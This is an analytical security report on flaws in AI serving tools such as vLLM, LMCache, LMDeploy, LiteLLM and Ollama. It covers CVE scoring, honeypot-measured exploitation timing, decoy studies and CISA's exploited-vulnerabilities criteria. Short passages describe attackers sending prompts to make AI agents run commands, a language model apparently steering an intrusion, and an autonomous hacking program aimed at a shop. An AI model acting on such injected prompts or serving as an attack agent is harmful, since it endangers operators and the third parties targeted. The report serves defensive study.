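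The same flaw has two CVEs with very different severity scores. Starlette's scores 6.5 out of 10, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48710* also rates the impact as moderate. vLLM's, listed in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), scores 9.1 because the flaw lets a stranger use a vLLM server without its key. OSTIF, a non-profit that organises security audits of open-source software, argues that the lower rating severely understates the effect.

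Both scores may be fair for what they describe, since Starlette's maintainers can't know what each program's access checks protect. But a small tool built on FastAPI may have no CVE of its own for this flaw, so its operator would see only the moderate rating, and only if they knew the tool used Starlette.

LMCache, a more specialised component, can run as a separate server that several vLLM processes share. On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, which lets anyone who can reach that server run code on it without logging in. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that no fixed version existed and that LMCache had published no advisory. vuln.today, which tracks CVEs, has since marked the flaw as having a patch.

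The cause is again pickle data accepted over an unauthenticated ZeroMQ connection, a mistake Meta had fixed two years earlier. The LMCache server accepts connections only from its own machine by default. But the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, makes the server accept connections on every network interface.

LMCache's 10,766 stars are a poor measure of how many servers run it, since an operator can install it to speed up vLLM without visiting its GitHub page. It can also be unclear which project a flaw should be counted under. One vLLM flaw lets a single request crash the engine, but only where vLLM uses LMCache's shared server. Chainguard's *CGA-g9r2-38f7-5w2r* flags a packaged version of LMCache because of a flaw in the vLLM code bundled with it. An inventory that lists only the main inference server would miss some of these problems.

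### Does AI bug finding reach small projects?

AI makes it easier to search code for mistakes, and the mistakes in AI software are mostly familiar ones. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories for packages related to language models. Injection flaws, which let an attacker insert commands or code, were the largest group, and unsafe unpacking of data was also among the most common types. A closer reading of 100 advisories found no type of coding weakness unique to language models. Someone who finds an error in one project can therefore try the same method on dozens of others with little extra work.

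Researchers are also building automated tests specifically for this software. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) is about fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks.

vLLM's record is what a rise in search effort would look like. GitLab lists one flaw from 2024, 18 from 2025 and 37 from 2026 up to 23 October. Some had been in the code for a long time: the login bypass affected every version from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. New code contributed too, since several of the recent flaws affect only features present from version 0.22.0 until 0.24.0. The advisories generally don't record whether a person or an AI found the flaw, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

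The search for vulnerabilities seems to be spreading. In 2026 someone reported that LMCache used a weak method of identifying cached data, and GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Gptcache package* lists a similar flaw in GPTCache, another caching project. vLLM had a related problem in 2025. On 6 October 2026, the day before JFrog's disclosure, a single GitHub account opened six more security reports against LMCache. The maintainers had not confirmed any of them when The Hacker News wrote about them the next day.

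But attention is still very uneven. In late October GitLab listed 56 flaws for vLLM and nine for SGLang, which had copied code from vLLM. LMDeploy's latest count dates from 1 September, before most of vLLM's autumn surge, so it can't show whether LMDeploy had a similar surge.

Finding more flaws also helps only if someone fixes them. In two of SGLang's CVE records, the reporter noted that the vendor was contacted early and did not respond. If people run cheap searches for flaws in small projects before those projects gain maintainers, users will hear about more flaws that have no fix. A short CVE list is therefore a poor reason for an operator to expect few urgent updates. In July 2026, LMCache had one known flaw, which was hard to exploit and required access to the machine. By the autumn, it had two critical flaws that strangers could exploit over a network.

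## How quickly are flaws in little-known AI tools attacked?

In four of the five best-documented cases from spring 2026, the first exploitation attempt came less than a day after GitHub's advisory. One company, Sysdig, documented all five. It sets up decoys when a serious advisory appears and records who tries to use the flaw. The marimo and LMDeploy cases are the main evidence that attackers now target little-known AI tools as readily as famous ones.

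### Marimo

Marimo includes a terminal, a window for typing commands to the machine. Its other connections checked for a login, but the terminal's did not, so anyone who could reach a copy of Marimo could run commands on the machine hosting it. The advisory appeared on GitHub at 21:50 UTC on 8 April, a time that GCVE's *GHSA-2679-6MX9-H9XC* (2026) also records. Sysdig saw the first attempt at 07:31 the next morning, 9 hours and 41 minutes later. The CVE record followed at 17:16, nearly ten hours after that attempt, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026).

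The attacker first ran a short script to check that the flaw worked, and disconnected after nine seconds. Two minutes later, someone connected from the same address and looked around the machine, apparently by hand. On a third visit, they took fake cloud keys from a configuration file. They returned more than an hour later to read the file again. Sysdig thinks a person was working through a list of targets.

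The evidence for a fast attack comes from a single attacker. Another 125 addresses probed the decoys in the first 12 hours without using the flaw. Port scanners visit almost any machine with a public address, and Sysdig doesn't say how many of the 125 were looking for marimo.

More attackers arrived within days. In *CVE-2026-39987 update*, Clark (2026), who directs Sysdig's threat research, counted 662 exploit events from 11 to 14 April and gave the number of source addresses as 11 in one place and 12 in another. Several attackers looked for passwords and keys. One installed remote-control malware, and another used a leaked password to get into a connected database. The attacker who got into the database produced 195 of the 662 events, so the event count is a poor measure of how many people were interested. Clark also mentions an "expanded fleet" of decoys, which would have caught more attackers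 even if the number of attackers had stayed the same. CISA added the flaw to its KEV list on 23 April (The Hacker News, 2026).

### LMDeploy

LMDeploy is a better test than marimo of whether attackers target niche inference servers, because it runs models itself and had well under half as many GitHub stars (7,798 in April 2026). Some of those models can answer questions about images, and the server fetches an image when a user sends a link to it. Affected versions didn't check whether the link led to an address inside the operator's own network, a flaw called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

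Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attempt to exploit the flaw came 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published its advisory. One IP address sent ten requests in about eight and a half minutes. The attacker tried to obtain cloud credentials, looked for databases on the same machine and tested whether the server could contact an outside address. The attacker also listed the server's other functions and tried one that cuts the connection between machines in a cluster.

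Sysdig calls the last three internal checks a scripted sweep because they came within 36 seconds. But they were 17 and 19 seconds apart, about as long as a person needs to edit a link and send it again. Either way, the visitor clearly knew what might be running behind an inference server.

### When the clock starts

The figure of 12 and a half hours counts from 21 April at 15:04 UTC, when the flaw appeared on GitHub's main advisory page, but there were two earlier notices. LMDeploy's maintainers published the advisory on their own project page on 18 April at 15:09, about 84 hours (three and a half days) before the exploit. The CVE record appeared on 20 April at 21:16, about 30 hours before it.

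Sysdig says it counts from the advisory's appearance on GitHub's main advisory page because most alerting tools get their information there. Advisories on project pages are hard to search, so a defender would have to watch each project separately. The main page is therefore a fair starting point for measuring how much warning defenders had, but a weaker one for measuring attackers' speed, since someone who followed LMDeploy closely could have begun three days earlier. Sysdig wouldn't have seen an attack in those three days, because it set up its LMDeploy decoy only after the main advisory appeared.

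The two dates used to be close together for most flaws. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) covers 288,604 advisories, some of which GitHub reviews before tools such as its own alert service pass them on. For advisories that began on a project's page after June 2022, the median wait for review was about 11 hours (0.45 days), and GitHub reviewed 90% within three days. LMDeploy's three-day gap was therefore unusually long for that period, which ended in August 2025.

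Delays have since worsened. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that advisories on project pages rose from about 650 a week to more than 5,000. From mid-April, processing took about a week, and later several weeks for a meaningful share of advisories. This can make attackers look faster than they are, because Sysdig measures the time to exploit from GitHub's notice, not the project's. If an attack comes four days after the project's notice, the time to exploit is one day when GitHub takes three days to publish its own, and minus six days when GitHub takes ten.

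Published averages are so far apart partly because they count from different starting points and cover different sets of flaws. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) cites Zero Day Clock data in which the median time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours in 2024. Garrity's median was 80 days. If the Zero Day Clock medians are grouped by publication year, the recent ones are also bound to look short, because flaws published in 2024 but first attacked four years later can't be in the data yet.

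### Five attacks compared

PraisonAI, a framework for running several AI agents together, was targeted the fastest of the five. It had about 7,100 GitHub stars and included an old server program with password checks turned off. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, reports that a scanner requested the list of agents 3 hours and 44 minutes after GitHub's advisory. The newest release on Python's package index was still vulnerable then, so updating immediately would not have helped.

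This is a borderline exploitation attempt. The scanner, which used the name CVE-Detector, made two passes of roughly 70 requests each. It confirmed that it could read the list without a password but did not run an agent. An attacker compiling targets for later might do this, but so might a researcher surveying the internet. The timing is also questionable. OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026) confirms that GitHub's advisory dates from 11 May, but OSV's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) shows that the CVE record had been public since 8 May, about 76 hours before the scan.

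Langflow is by far the most popular of the five. Its flaw, CVE-2026-33017, let a stranger run code with a single request. Sysdig saw the first attempt on 18 March, just under 20 hours after the advisory. Six IP addresses exploited the flaw in the first 48 hours, but four of them sent identical code and probably belonged to one operator. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers.

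LiteLLM, with more than 22,000 stars, had the longest gap between disclosure and the first attack attempt. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that the first attempt came 36 hours and 7 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database, and that it targeted the gateway's stored keys. LiteLLM's maintainers had published the advisory on their own page on 20 April, about 127 hours before the attempt.

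The star counts below are the ones Sysdig gave when it reported each attack, between March and May 2026.

| Tool | GitHub stars | Time from GitHub's main advisory | Time from earliest known notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI | about 7,100 | 3 h 44 min | about 76 h (CVE record) |
| LMDeploy | 7,798 | 12 h 31 min | about 84 h (project page) |
| marimo | about 20,000 | 9 h 41 min | 9 h 41 min (same advisory) |
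| LiteLLM | over 22,000 | 36 h 7 min | about 127 h (project page) |
| Langflow | over 145,000 | 19 h 59 min | 19 h 59 min (same advisory) |

By Sysdig's timings, the rank correlation between stars and time to exploit is +0.8. Attackers tended to reach the less popular tools sooner, the opposite of what the traditional view would predict. But with only five cases, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 13% of the time if the order were random. Without PraisonAI, the correlation falls to +0.6.

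When time is measured from the earliest known notice, the correlation is −0.1, so no pattern remains. This figure could change, because marimo or Langflow may also have had an earlier notice that these sources don't mention.

### The attacks that nobody reports

Even a reliable correlation would not show whether popularity makes an attack more likely, because attackers targeted all five of these tools. Operators need to know how likely an attack is, and estimating that also requires data on the advisories that attackers ignored.

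The published cases could be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in one year 1,000 advisories appear for little-known tools and 20 for famous ones, and that attackers use 2% of the flaws in little-known tools and 50% of those in famous tools. They would use 20 flaws in little-known tools and 10 in famous ones. Two-thirds of the incident reports would then be about little-known tools, even though a flaw in a famous tool was 25 times as likely to be used.

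The number of ignored advisories is unknown, but it must be large. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, and PraisonAI's is the only one of the five from that month. About 14% of the reviewed advisories in Segal and colleagues' data were critical. At that rate, May would have had roughly 225 critical ones, not including PraisonAI's, which OSV lists at a severity of 7.3 out of ten. Many of the 225 would have concerned code libraries that outsiders can't reach directly, so the comparison doesn't give an attack rate, but it gives an idea of how much a handful of incident reports leaves out.

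Sysdig chooses which advisories to set up decoys for and which results to publish, and both choices favour flaws that are easy to exploit. None of the five attackers needed a password, and most of the flaws took only a request or two to exploit. That ease could explain why the flaws were attacked so quickly, regardless of how popular the tools were.

Sysdig set up its decoys for marimo, LMDeploy and Langflow after the advisories had appeared, so it would have missed any attacks in the first few hours, and the true first attempt may have been earlier than the recorded one. However, the first attempt on any one of many decoys comes sooner than the first attempt on a typical machine. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) describes a vulnerable Langflow decoy that VulnCheck put online on 12 May. An attacker first opened an interactive session on it almost eight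 days later, although Langflow by then had 153,000 stars and a long record of attacks.

Most attack traffic also comes after the first attempts. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) compared exploit traffic with the timing of disclosure and found that coordinated disclosure was effective only 56% of the time by a yes-or-no measure from earlier research, but prevented exploitation about 95% of the time when measured by the traffic that individual machines received. An operator who installs a fix on the second day is too late to stop the first attacker but may still avoid nearly all the others.

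A decoy records what an attacker did to a machine that looked real, so it also can't show how many people were harmed. None of Sysdig's reports on the five tools gives the number of real servers that attackers broke into.

These gaps weaken some of Sysdig's claims more than others. A single attack on LMDeploy is enough to refute the belief that attackers target only widely deployed software, and Sysdig has shown several. Its broader claim, that any internet-facing application with a critical advisory is a target, can't be supported by observed attacks alone. These cases also don't include the least popular tools. PraisonAI and LMDeploy each have more than 7,000 stars, well above the 500-star cutoff that removed most of Majidi and colleagues' search results. Operators of a tool with 300 stars have almost no evidence about their own risk.

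### A study that could settle it

Researchers could use decoys to measure the effect of popularity. They would group AI serving tools that accept network connections by star count, for example below 1,000, from 1,000 to 10,000, and above 10,000. They would then choose projects at random from each group and put the same number of decoys online for each, using the same cloud companies and regions.

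The decoys should be running before any advisory appears. When a maintainer publishes one, the researchers would leave some decoys vulnerable and update the rest. Visits to both kinds would show the level of background scanning, and attempts to use the flaw would show interest in that particular advisory. The researchers would watch every advisory for the same period, perhaps 90 days, and publish all the results, including those for advisories that drew no attempts. They would also need to write down in advance what counts as an attempt, so that they don't have to decide afterward how to classify a case like PraisonAI's. Star counts should date from before the advisory, since news of an attack can bring a project more stars.

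The analysis would compare how the share of flaws attacked grows day by day in popular and little-known tools, after accounting for severity and whether the flaw requires a login. If attackers used 30% of the flaws in popular tools within a month and 15% of those in little-known ones, about 120 advisories in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Smaller differences or lower attack rates would require many more.

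Segal and colleagues have released their advisory data and scripts, and they collected star counts for the affected projects, so a similar list of AI tools with star counts should be feasible. Clark writes that Sysdig already runs decoys at several cloud companies to measure the time from advisory to exploitation. If Sysdig published a list of every advisory it had prepared a decoy for, including those that drew no attack, outsiders could calculate a rough attack rate, although the sample still wouldn't be random.

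No one appears to have run the full study. The closest work from 2026 is probably VulnCheck's, because Reiter and colleagues used real vulnerable copies of Langflow and followed intruders for weeks. They report more than 15,000 successful attempts using three Langflow flaws. But their work covers only one very popular tool, so it can't compare popular tools with obscure ones. One intruder also mined cryptocurrency on a decoy and then used it to look for further targets, so a larger study using real software as bait would have to limit what its decoys could reach.

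### Did AI models write the exploits?

Sysdig attributes the speed to AI, which it says has made exploits cheap. It argues that LMDeploy's advisory, which named the affected file and setting and included the vulnerable code, was in effect "an input prompt" for a commercial language model. An attacker could paste it in and receive a possible exploit. This would bring the attacker's cost, *c* in the profit calculation, close to zero for a tool of any size.

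The explanation is plausible, but it goes beyond what Sysdig observed. Sysdig recorded when the attempts arrived and what the attackers did, and it found no public exploit code at the time of the marimo, LMDeploy and Langflow attacks. It inferred that the attackers had worked from the advisory text, which was detailed enough for that. They could also have studied the published fix, used someone else's private exploit or, in LMDeploy's case, started from the project's earlier notice. The claim that an AI model wrote the exploits is a further inference, because nobody saw them being written. Sysdig judged that the intruder's exploration of the marimo decoy looked manual rather than AI-driven.

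The absence of public exploit code is weak evidence that attackers used AI, because they were exploiting flaws without it well before the 2026 cases. According to Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, an older report, attackers had exploited 3.7% of CVEs published since 2017, but only 1.3% were both exploited and had published exploit code. Nearly two-thirds of the exploited flaws therefore had no published code.

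Ordinary automation can also reduce the work needed to attack little-known tools. The first requests to the Langflow decoys were labeled as coming from Nuclei, a widely used scanner that can check for a new flaw once someone writes a short template for it. Sysdig found no official template for this flaw, so someone had probably written one privately. Whoever probed PraisonAI also used a scanner that tested for many kinds of software in one run. An attacker with such a tool can add another niche product with very little work. For flaws this simple, a competent person could write the check by hand in well under nine hours.

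There is better evidence that attackers use AI once they are inside. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes an intrusion on 10 May that began with the marimo flaw and ended with the theft of an internal database little more than an hour later. In the last stage, the intruder ran eight sessions from six addresses in under two minutes. The commands included a note in Chinese meaning "see what else we can do", and the intruder requested a database table based on a guess about which application the database belonged to. Clark concludes that a language model was choosing the steps as it went. Each sign has other possible explanations, but together they are good evidence for this conclusion.

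That attack came a month after the advisory, when working exploits for the marimo flaw had been in use for weeks, so it isn't evidence of who or what wrote the first one. Clark argues that an AI agent can adapt to an unfamiliar system, so an attacker no longer has to prepare a separate script for each kind of target. This would make small projects more attractive to attackers, who would have less work to do both before and after a break-in.

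Flaws that are harder to exploit would better test Sysdig's explanation. If attackers are fast because of AI models, the time to exploit should also be falling for flaws that take many steps to use or whose advisories give few details. The five cases can't show whether that is happening, because in each of them the attacker could start with a simple request and learn from the advisory where to send it.

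## Which AI serving tools draw the most attacks, and why?

Ollama and LiteLLM appear most often in public reports of attacks on AI serving tools, but nobody seems to have published a fair ranking. Most of the evidence comes from honeypots, which usually imitate well-known products and can't record attacks on tools they don't imitate.

### What the decoys imitated

Two studies covered the winter of 2025–26. GreyNoise, which tracks internet scanning, ran decoys of Ollama only. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes decoys that the company Pillar Security made to look like exposed AI infrastructure. These attracted people looking for model servers and for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

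Zenity Labs, the research team of an AI-security company, set up decoys that imitated Ollama, LiteLLM, OpenClaw and LangServe, a tool for putting online applications built with the LangChain toolkit. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* explains that the team spread the decoys across several cloud companies and regions to help tell internet-wide scanning from targeted attacks. Wiz imitated a wider range of tools, including LiteLLM, Ollama, LangChain, the agent builders Langflow and Flowise, and ChromaDB, a database where models search for relevant text.

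Three more studies followed. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) put 14 imitation services on one machine, including imitations of vLLM and Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) ran four decoys of Ollama, two at a cloud company and two on a university network. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) used 14 decoys of LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama.

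| Study | When | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions |
| Cohen and Fogel | 40 days, December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions |
| Zenity Labs | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | about 91,000 reconnaissance requests |
| Wiz | 90 days, published August 2026 | no counts released |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests |
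| Elzer and colleagues | 29 June to 20 September 2026 | 290,887 requests |
| Lenhard | four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests |

The two Ollama-only studies give figures for Ollama but none for other products. Zenity Labs sorted its requests by type, not by product, and Cohen and Fogel gave only a single total. Hammouchi and Lenzini report that activity concentrated on the most commonly exposed services, which fits the view that popular tools draw more attacks. But they don't give the figures, and they warn that data from one location over eight weeks can't support general claims.

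### What the studies counted as an attack

Most of the recorded traffic didn't involve a flaw. In one of the two campaigns GreyNoise saw, visitors asked Ollama to download a model from an address they controlled, to see whether the server would connect. This was attempted server-side request forgery, but GreyNoise thinks the visitors were probably security researchers or bounty hunters.

The other campaign began on 28 December 2025 and produced 88% of the sessions. In eleven days, two IP addresses opened 80,469 sessions, mostly to ask trivial questions such as how many states the United States has. The answers would show which models were working. GreyNoise attributes this campaign to a professional attacker because both addresses had a history of exploiting vulnerabilities, more than 200 in all. This campaign was probably criminal but didn't use a flaw, while the first, which tried to use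 one, was probably research.

The number of attacks in Zenity's data depends heavily on what counts as an attack. *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts. Separately, Zenity Labs counted about 60,000 requests that checked whether a server was working and which version it ran, and about 31,000 more that read its list of models. Two addresses sent about 44,000 one-word greetings between them, apparently almost three-quarters of the 60,000. A single persistent visitor can therefore make one product look like the most attacked.

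The later studies recorded a similar mix. In the data from Elzer and colleagues, 79% of requests were for information about the server or its models. Lenhard puts the share at about three-quarters, and found that only 6% of addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. Elzer and colleagues acknowledge that some of this traffic comes from research scanners such as Shodan and Censys.

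### Why the totals can't rank the tools

None of the seven studies names SGLang or LMDeploy among the products it imitated, so the lack of reported attacks on the two in these data doesn't show whether attackers leave them alone. Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy did draw an attack.

Where a decoy is hosted can also greatly affect how many requests it receives. Elzer and colleagues ran two Ollama decoys, a simple one and a more realistic one that remembered earlier requests, at both the cloud company DigitalOcean and a university. For each version, the cloud copy received 3.3 times as many requests as the university copy. Someone who compared an Ollama decoy in the cloud with an SGLang decoy at a university could mistake this difference for an effect of popularity. A few heavy visitors account for much of the difference. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, while the median visitor sent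 two or three.

The studies aren't fully independent either. One of the two addresses in the larger campaign GreyNoise recorded accounted for 30,514 sessions and belongs to a block that Cohen and Fogel link to silver.inc, a marketplace that resells model access without authorization. Both sets of decoys were online at the time, so they may have recorded the same operation.

Cohen and Fogel named that operation Bizarre Bazaar. On their investigation page, they attribute their 35,000 sessions to several attackers, so the total doesn't measure the operation's size. By late January, a separate campaign looking for MCP servers was producing 60% of the traffic.

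### LiteLLM and the keys it holds

LiteLLM stands out in the studies that covered several products. Attackers tried to exploit at least five of its flaws on decoys in 2026: two on Wiz's decoys, two on Zenity's and the one Sysdig reported.

Whether this supports the view that popularity predicts attacks depends on how popularity is measured. Zenity puts LiteLLM's downloads at close to 100 million a month, but in spring 2026 LiteLLM had about 15% as many GitHub stars as Langflow. A security team that ranked its tools by stars would have put LiteLLM well down the list.

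The credentials it holds offer another explanation. Hammouchi and Lenzini searched all the requests they had stored for hidden code and found attack code in 601 of them. All 601 went to the LiteLLM imitation, although the machine offered 13 other services. (The decoy didn't save code sent to its imitation of the Jupyter notebook, so they may have missed some there.)

The code was written to steal credentials. It looked first at LiteLLM's own process and checked about 80 settings that often contain keys for services such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud. It could then use the machine's cloud identity to open other stores of secrets. But the requests came from only three addresses, so they are better evidence of what attackers want from a gateway than of how many attackers are looking for it.

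Zenity's decoys recorded attempts to steal the same kind of keys. Almost 3,000 of the attack attempts, from more than 20 addresses, used a LiteLLM flaw to make the gateway send its keys to a server the attacker controlled. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* describes another 569 requests, aimed at a function that lets administrators test their filtering code. Together, the two groups make up roughly a third of Zenity's total.

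Stolen keys are easy to sell. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for model credentials and victims whose fraudulent cloud bills ran into the hundreds of thousands. According to Cohen and Fogel, silver.inc resold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. A gateway with keys for several providers has a higher *v*, the value of breaking into one machine in the profit calculation, so it could be worth attacking even if far fewer copies were installed.

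Attackers aren't only after keys, though. On Wiz's decoys, they used one LiteLLM flaw to install a cryptocurrency miner, which would earn money on almost any machine. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) reports both credential theft and cryptomining on exposed AI workloads. Credential theft also isn't limited to gateways. An intruder stole the credentials from a Flowise decoy run by the security company Sekoia and then tried to misuse the decoy's AI agent.

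### Open ports, missing passwords and easy flaws

A familiar port makes a program easy to find, no matter how many GitHub stars it has. Cohen and Fogel report that attackers used Shodan and Censys to look for Ollama on its usual port and for OpenAI-style servers on port 8000. vLLM and LangServe both commonly use port 8000, so someone searching that port for one will also find the other. On average, silver.inc tested a server two to eight hours after public scanning.

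Default settings affect what a visitor can do. Zenity Labs notes that LiteLLM accepts connections from any network by default and leaves the operator to set up authentication. OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default and requires a login, but people still expose unprotected copies.

The best evidence on missing passwords comes from a scan of real servers by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026, reported in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). Of 7,675 open Ollama servers, 4,209 (55%) had signs of outside access in their lists of installed models. Some entries looked like markers left by automated visitors, and others were models loaded from a bare internet address.

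Some of these visitors may have been researchers. But someone can use an installed model without adding anything to the list, so the share of servers with uninvited visitors could be higher than 55%. The figures cover only Ollama, so they can't show whether open copies of less popular servers get fewer uninvited visitors.

Most visitors to an unprotected server don't seem to try to exploit software flaws. Elzer and colleagues recorded 3,832 requests to download a model, which anyone can make on an unprotected Ollama server. Only about 100 download or upload requests gave a file path or web address instead of a model name, a common sign that someone is trying a known flaw.

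Attackers also prefer easy methods when a server requires a key. The LiteLLM function that the 569 requests targeted needs an administrator's key, and the senders tried 47 guesses, all defaults or similar phrases. On 15 April, five days after disclosure and on the day LiteLLM released a fix, 520 identical requests arrived with harmless code to test whether the key worked and the function would run it.

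Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes these as hundreds of exploitation attempts. But at most 49 of the 569 requests could have used the flaw itself, which lets code escape from a restricted environment. The rest, more than ten times as many, were an easier check that ran harmless code, using the function as its developers intended.

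Another LiteLLM flaw took hardly any skill to exploit. Affected versions accepted any login token for their MCP functions, even a single character, and attackers exploited this on Wiz's decoys. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the flaw affected versions before 1.84.0.

These explanations are hard to separate because several often apply to the same tool. Ollama, for example, is popular, has a recognisable port and doesn't require a password. To measure each effect, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, such as by adding a password to half of a set of identical Ollama decoys.

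### One request for many products

vLLM, SGLang, LMDeploy, LiteLLM and Ollama all accept requests in OpenAI's format, so an intruder can send the same request to any of them without knowing which one is running. One standard address lists the models, and another accepts prompts.

In the larger campaign GreyNoise recorded, the decoys imitated Ollama, which people mostly use to run models with public weights. But visitors also asked for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and tried both OpenAI's and Google's request formats. GreyNoise concludes that they were looking for misconfigured proxies that would give them free access to paid models. They seem to have tried the same requests on any server that might respond. Cobalt's *Building Honey-AI*, which describes another decoy project, says attackers usually don't know at first what they have reached, so they test several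 formats and reuse their tools.

This changes *N* in the profit calculation. When an attack exploits one product's flaw, *N* is the number of vulnerable copies of that product, but when it sends a request in a standard format, *N* is the number of open servers of any kind that accept the request. Suppose 50 out of 20,000 such servers run a little-known program. Nobody would write a tool for those 50 alone, but an attacker who tests all 20,000 reaches them with almost no extra work. An attacker who searches an index only for the word "Ollama" would still miss them.

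Zenity recorded what some attackers do with an open model. One group had set up a decoy as a backup in its own routing system. When its paid credits ran out, the group ran a workflow with five AI sub-agents through the decoy. Another attacker connected an autonomous hacking program to a decoy and directed the program at a French online shop. For purposes like these, the choice of program serving the model hardly matters, as long as it can process the request.

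The argument is weaker for software flaws, since most exist in only one product. An attack on LiteLLM's code-testing function would fail on Ollama. Exceptions include flaws in shared components, such as Starlette, and flaws that come from shared design choices. Wiz warns that any tool could have the weakness behind the cryptomining attacks if it tests an MCP connection by running whatever command the user supplies.

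Attackers can also try to manipulate the model itself. Wiz saw this on decoys of LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, a program for connecting online services. Attackers sent prompts designed to make an AI agent run a command and contact an outside address. The contact would show the sender that the attempt had worked. Wiz didn't capture the wording, but writing such a prompt takes little knowledge of the product's code.

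Researchers could test how much the product name matters by running two identical decoys that accept OpenAI-style requests on port 8000, one identifying itself as vLLM and the other using an invented name. If both received similar numbers of requests, the name would matter little to these visitors. If the vLLM decoy received far more, that would suggest people search for vLLM specifically.

### Tools written for one product

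Most of the traffic in the *OllamaDrama* study was meant for Ollama. About 78% of the requests that Elzer and colleagues recorded used endpoints specific to Ollama's interface, and 21% asked for the model list in the standard format. Requests for Ollama's own model list came from 979 IP addresses, compared with 203 for the standard one. The decoys listened only on Ollama's port, which would attract people looking for Ollama, and the published counts don't include the standard chat endpoint. Even so, many visitors were using tools written for Ollama.

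The evidence of specialised work is stronger for LiteLLM. Intruders on Wiz's decoys took the gateway's master key from memory and checked the places where LiteLLM usually keeps its settings. The attackers who installed the miner also sent back a valid reply so that LiteLLM's connection test would appear to succeed. An attacker accidentally sent a working session through one of Zenity's decoys, which led Zenity to discover a scanner built to find public LiteLLM servers. The credential-stealing program that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured was still being developed. A second version, which added support for Microsoft's Azure cloud and Kubernetes, arrived three days after the first.

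Tools like these support the traditional view that a large install base makes an attack worth building, but a large install base helps attackers mainly after they have found a server. People looking for free model access will probably find and use a little-known inference server with no password just as they do an open Ollama server, though fewer of them will know where the lesser-known program keeps its keys.

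But obscurity doesn't protect those keys much. The program in Hammouchi and Lenzini's study started with LiteLLM, then examined every process on the machine, and could recognise about two dozen kinds of key by their format alone. An attacker who found any way to run code on an obscure server could use the same program there unchanged.

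## How does CISA's exploited-vulnerabilities list work, and which AI tools are on it?

By late November 2026, CISA's KEV list included flaws in Langflow, LiteLLM, marimo, MLflow and several other tools that people run alongside AI models. It had no entries for vLLM, SGLang, Ollama, llama.cpp, Triton or LMDeploy. The listed tools aren't simply the most popular ones, which may be partly because of how CISA decides what to add.

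### What a flaw needs to get on the list

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw: it must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and users must have a clear way to deal with it. Listing doesn't depend on how many people run the software or how easy the flaw would be to exploit.

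Getting a CVE number is usually a formality, but it can take time. The first attack on marimo came nearly ten hours before the CVE record, so CISA could not have listed the flaw that night. In *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, a post on CISA's blog, Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley describe working with vendors and open-source projects to get CVE numbers for flaws that attackers are already using.

For the condition about a remedy, CISA's staff search vendor sites, forums and mailing lists for a patch. If they find none, they press the vendor for one, which can take days. Goldstein and colleagues write that another suitable mitigation is enough when no official patch exists, and CISA's rules tell agencies to remove a product they can't update.

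LMCache's critical flaw had no fix when The Hacker News reported it, but operators could have kept strangers out by making the server accept connections only from its own machine. Because such a remedy existed, an unpatched flaw of this kind could probably qualify for CISA's list if attackers used it.

### What counts as exploitation

CISA defines exploitation as someone running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts count too. CISA classes an attack on a honeypot as an attempt even if the code runs, because the attacker gets no real information. Scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code (a published demonstration that a flaw works) don't count. The attacker must have meant to succeed and acted against a live system.

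The attacks from spring 2026 illustrate what CISA would count as exploitation. On the marimo decoys, the one visitor who opened a terminal and took the fake cloud keys would count, but the 125 addresses that only probed would not. The visit to PraisonAI looks more like scanning because it stopped at reading the list of agents. If bounty hunters made the SSRF attempts on GreyNoise's Ollama decoys, CISA would treat them as research.

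One attacker's attempt is enough for CISA to count a flaw as exploited. The list therefore doesn't distinguish a flaw that someone tried once on a decoy from one that criminals have used against thousands of companies, so it can't be used to measure the volume of attacks.

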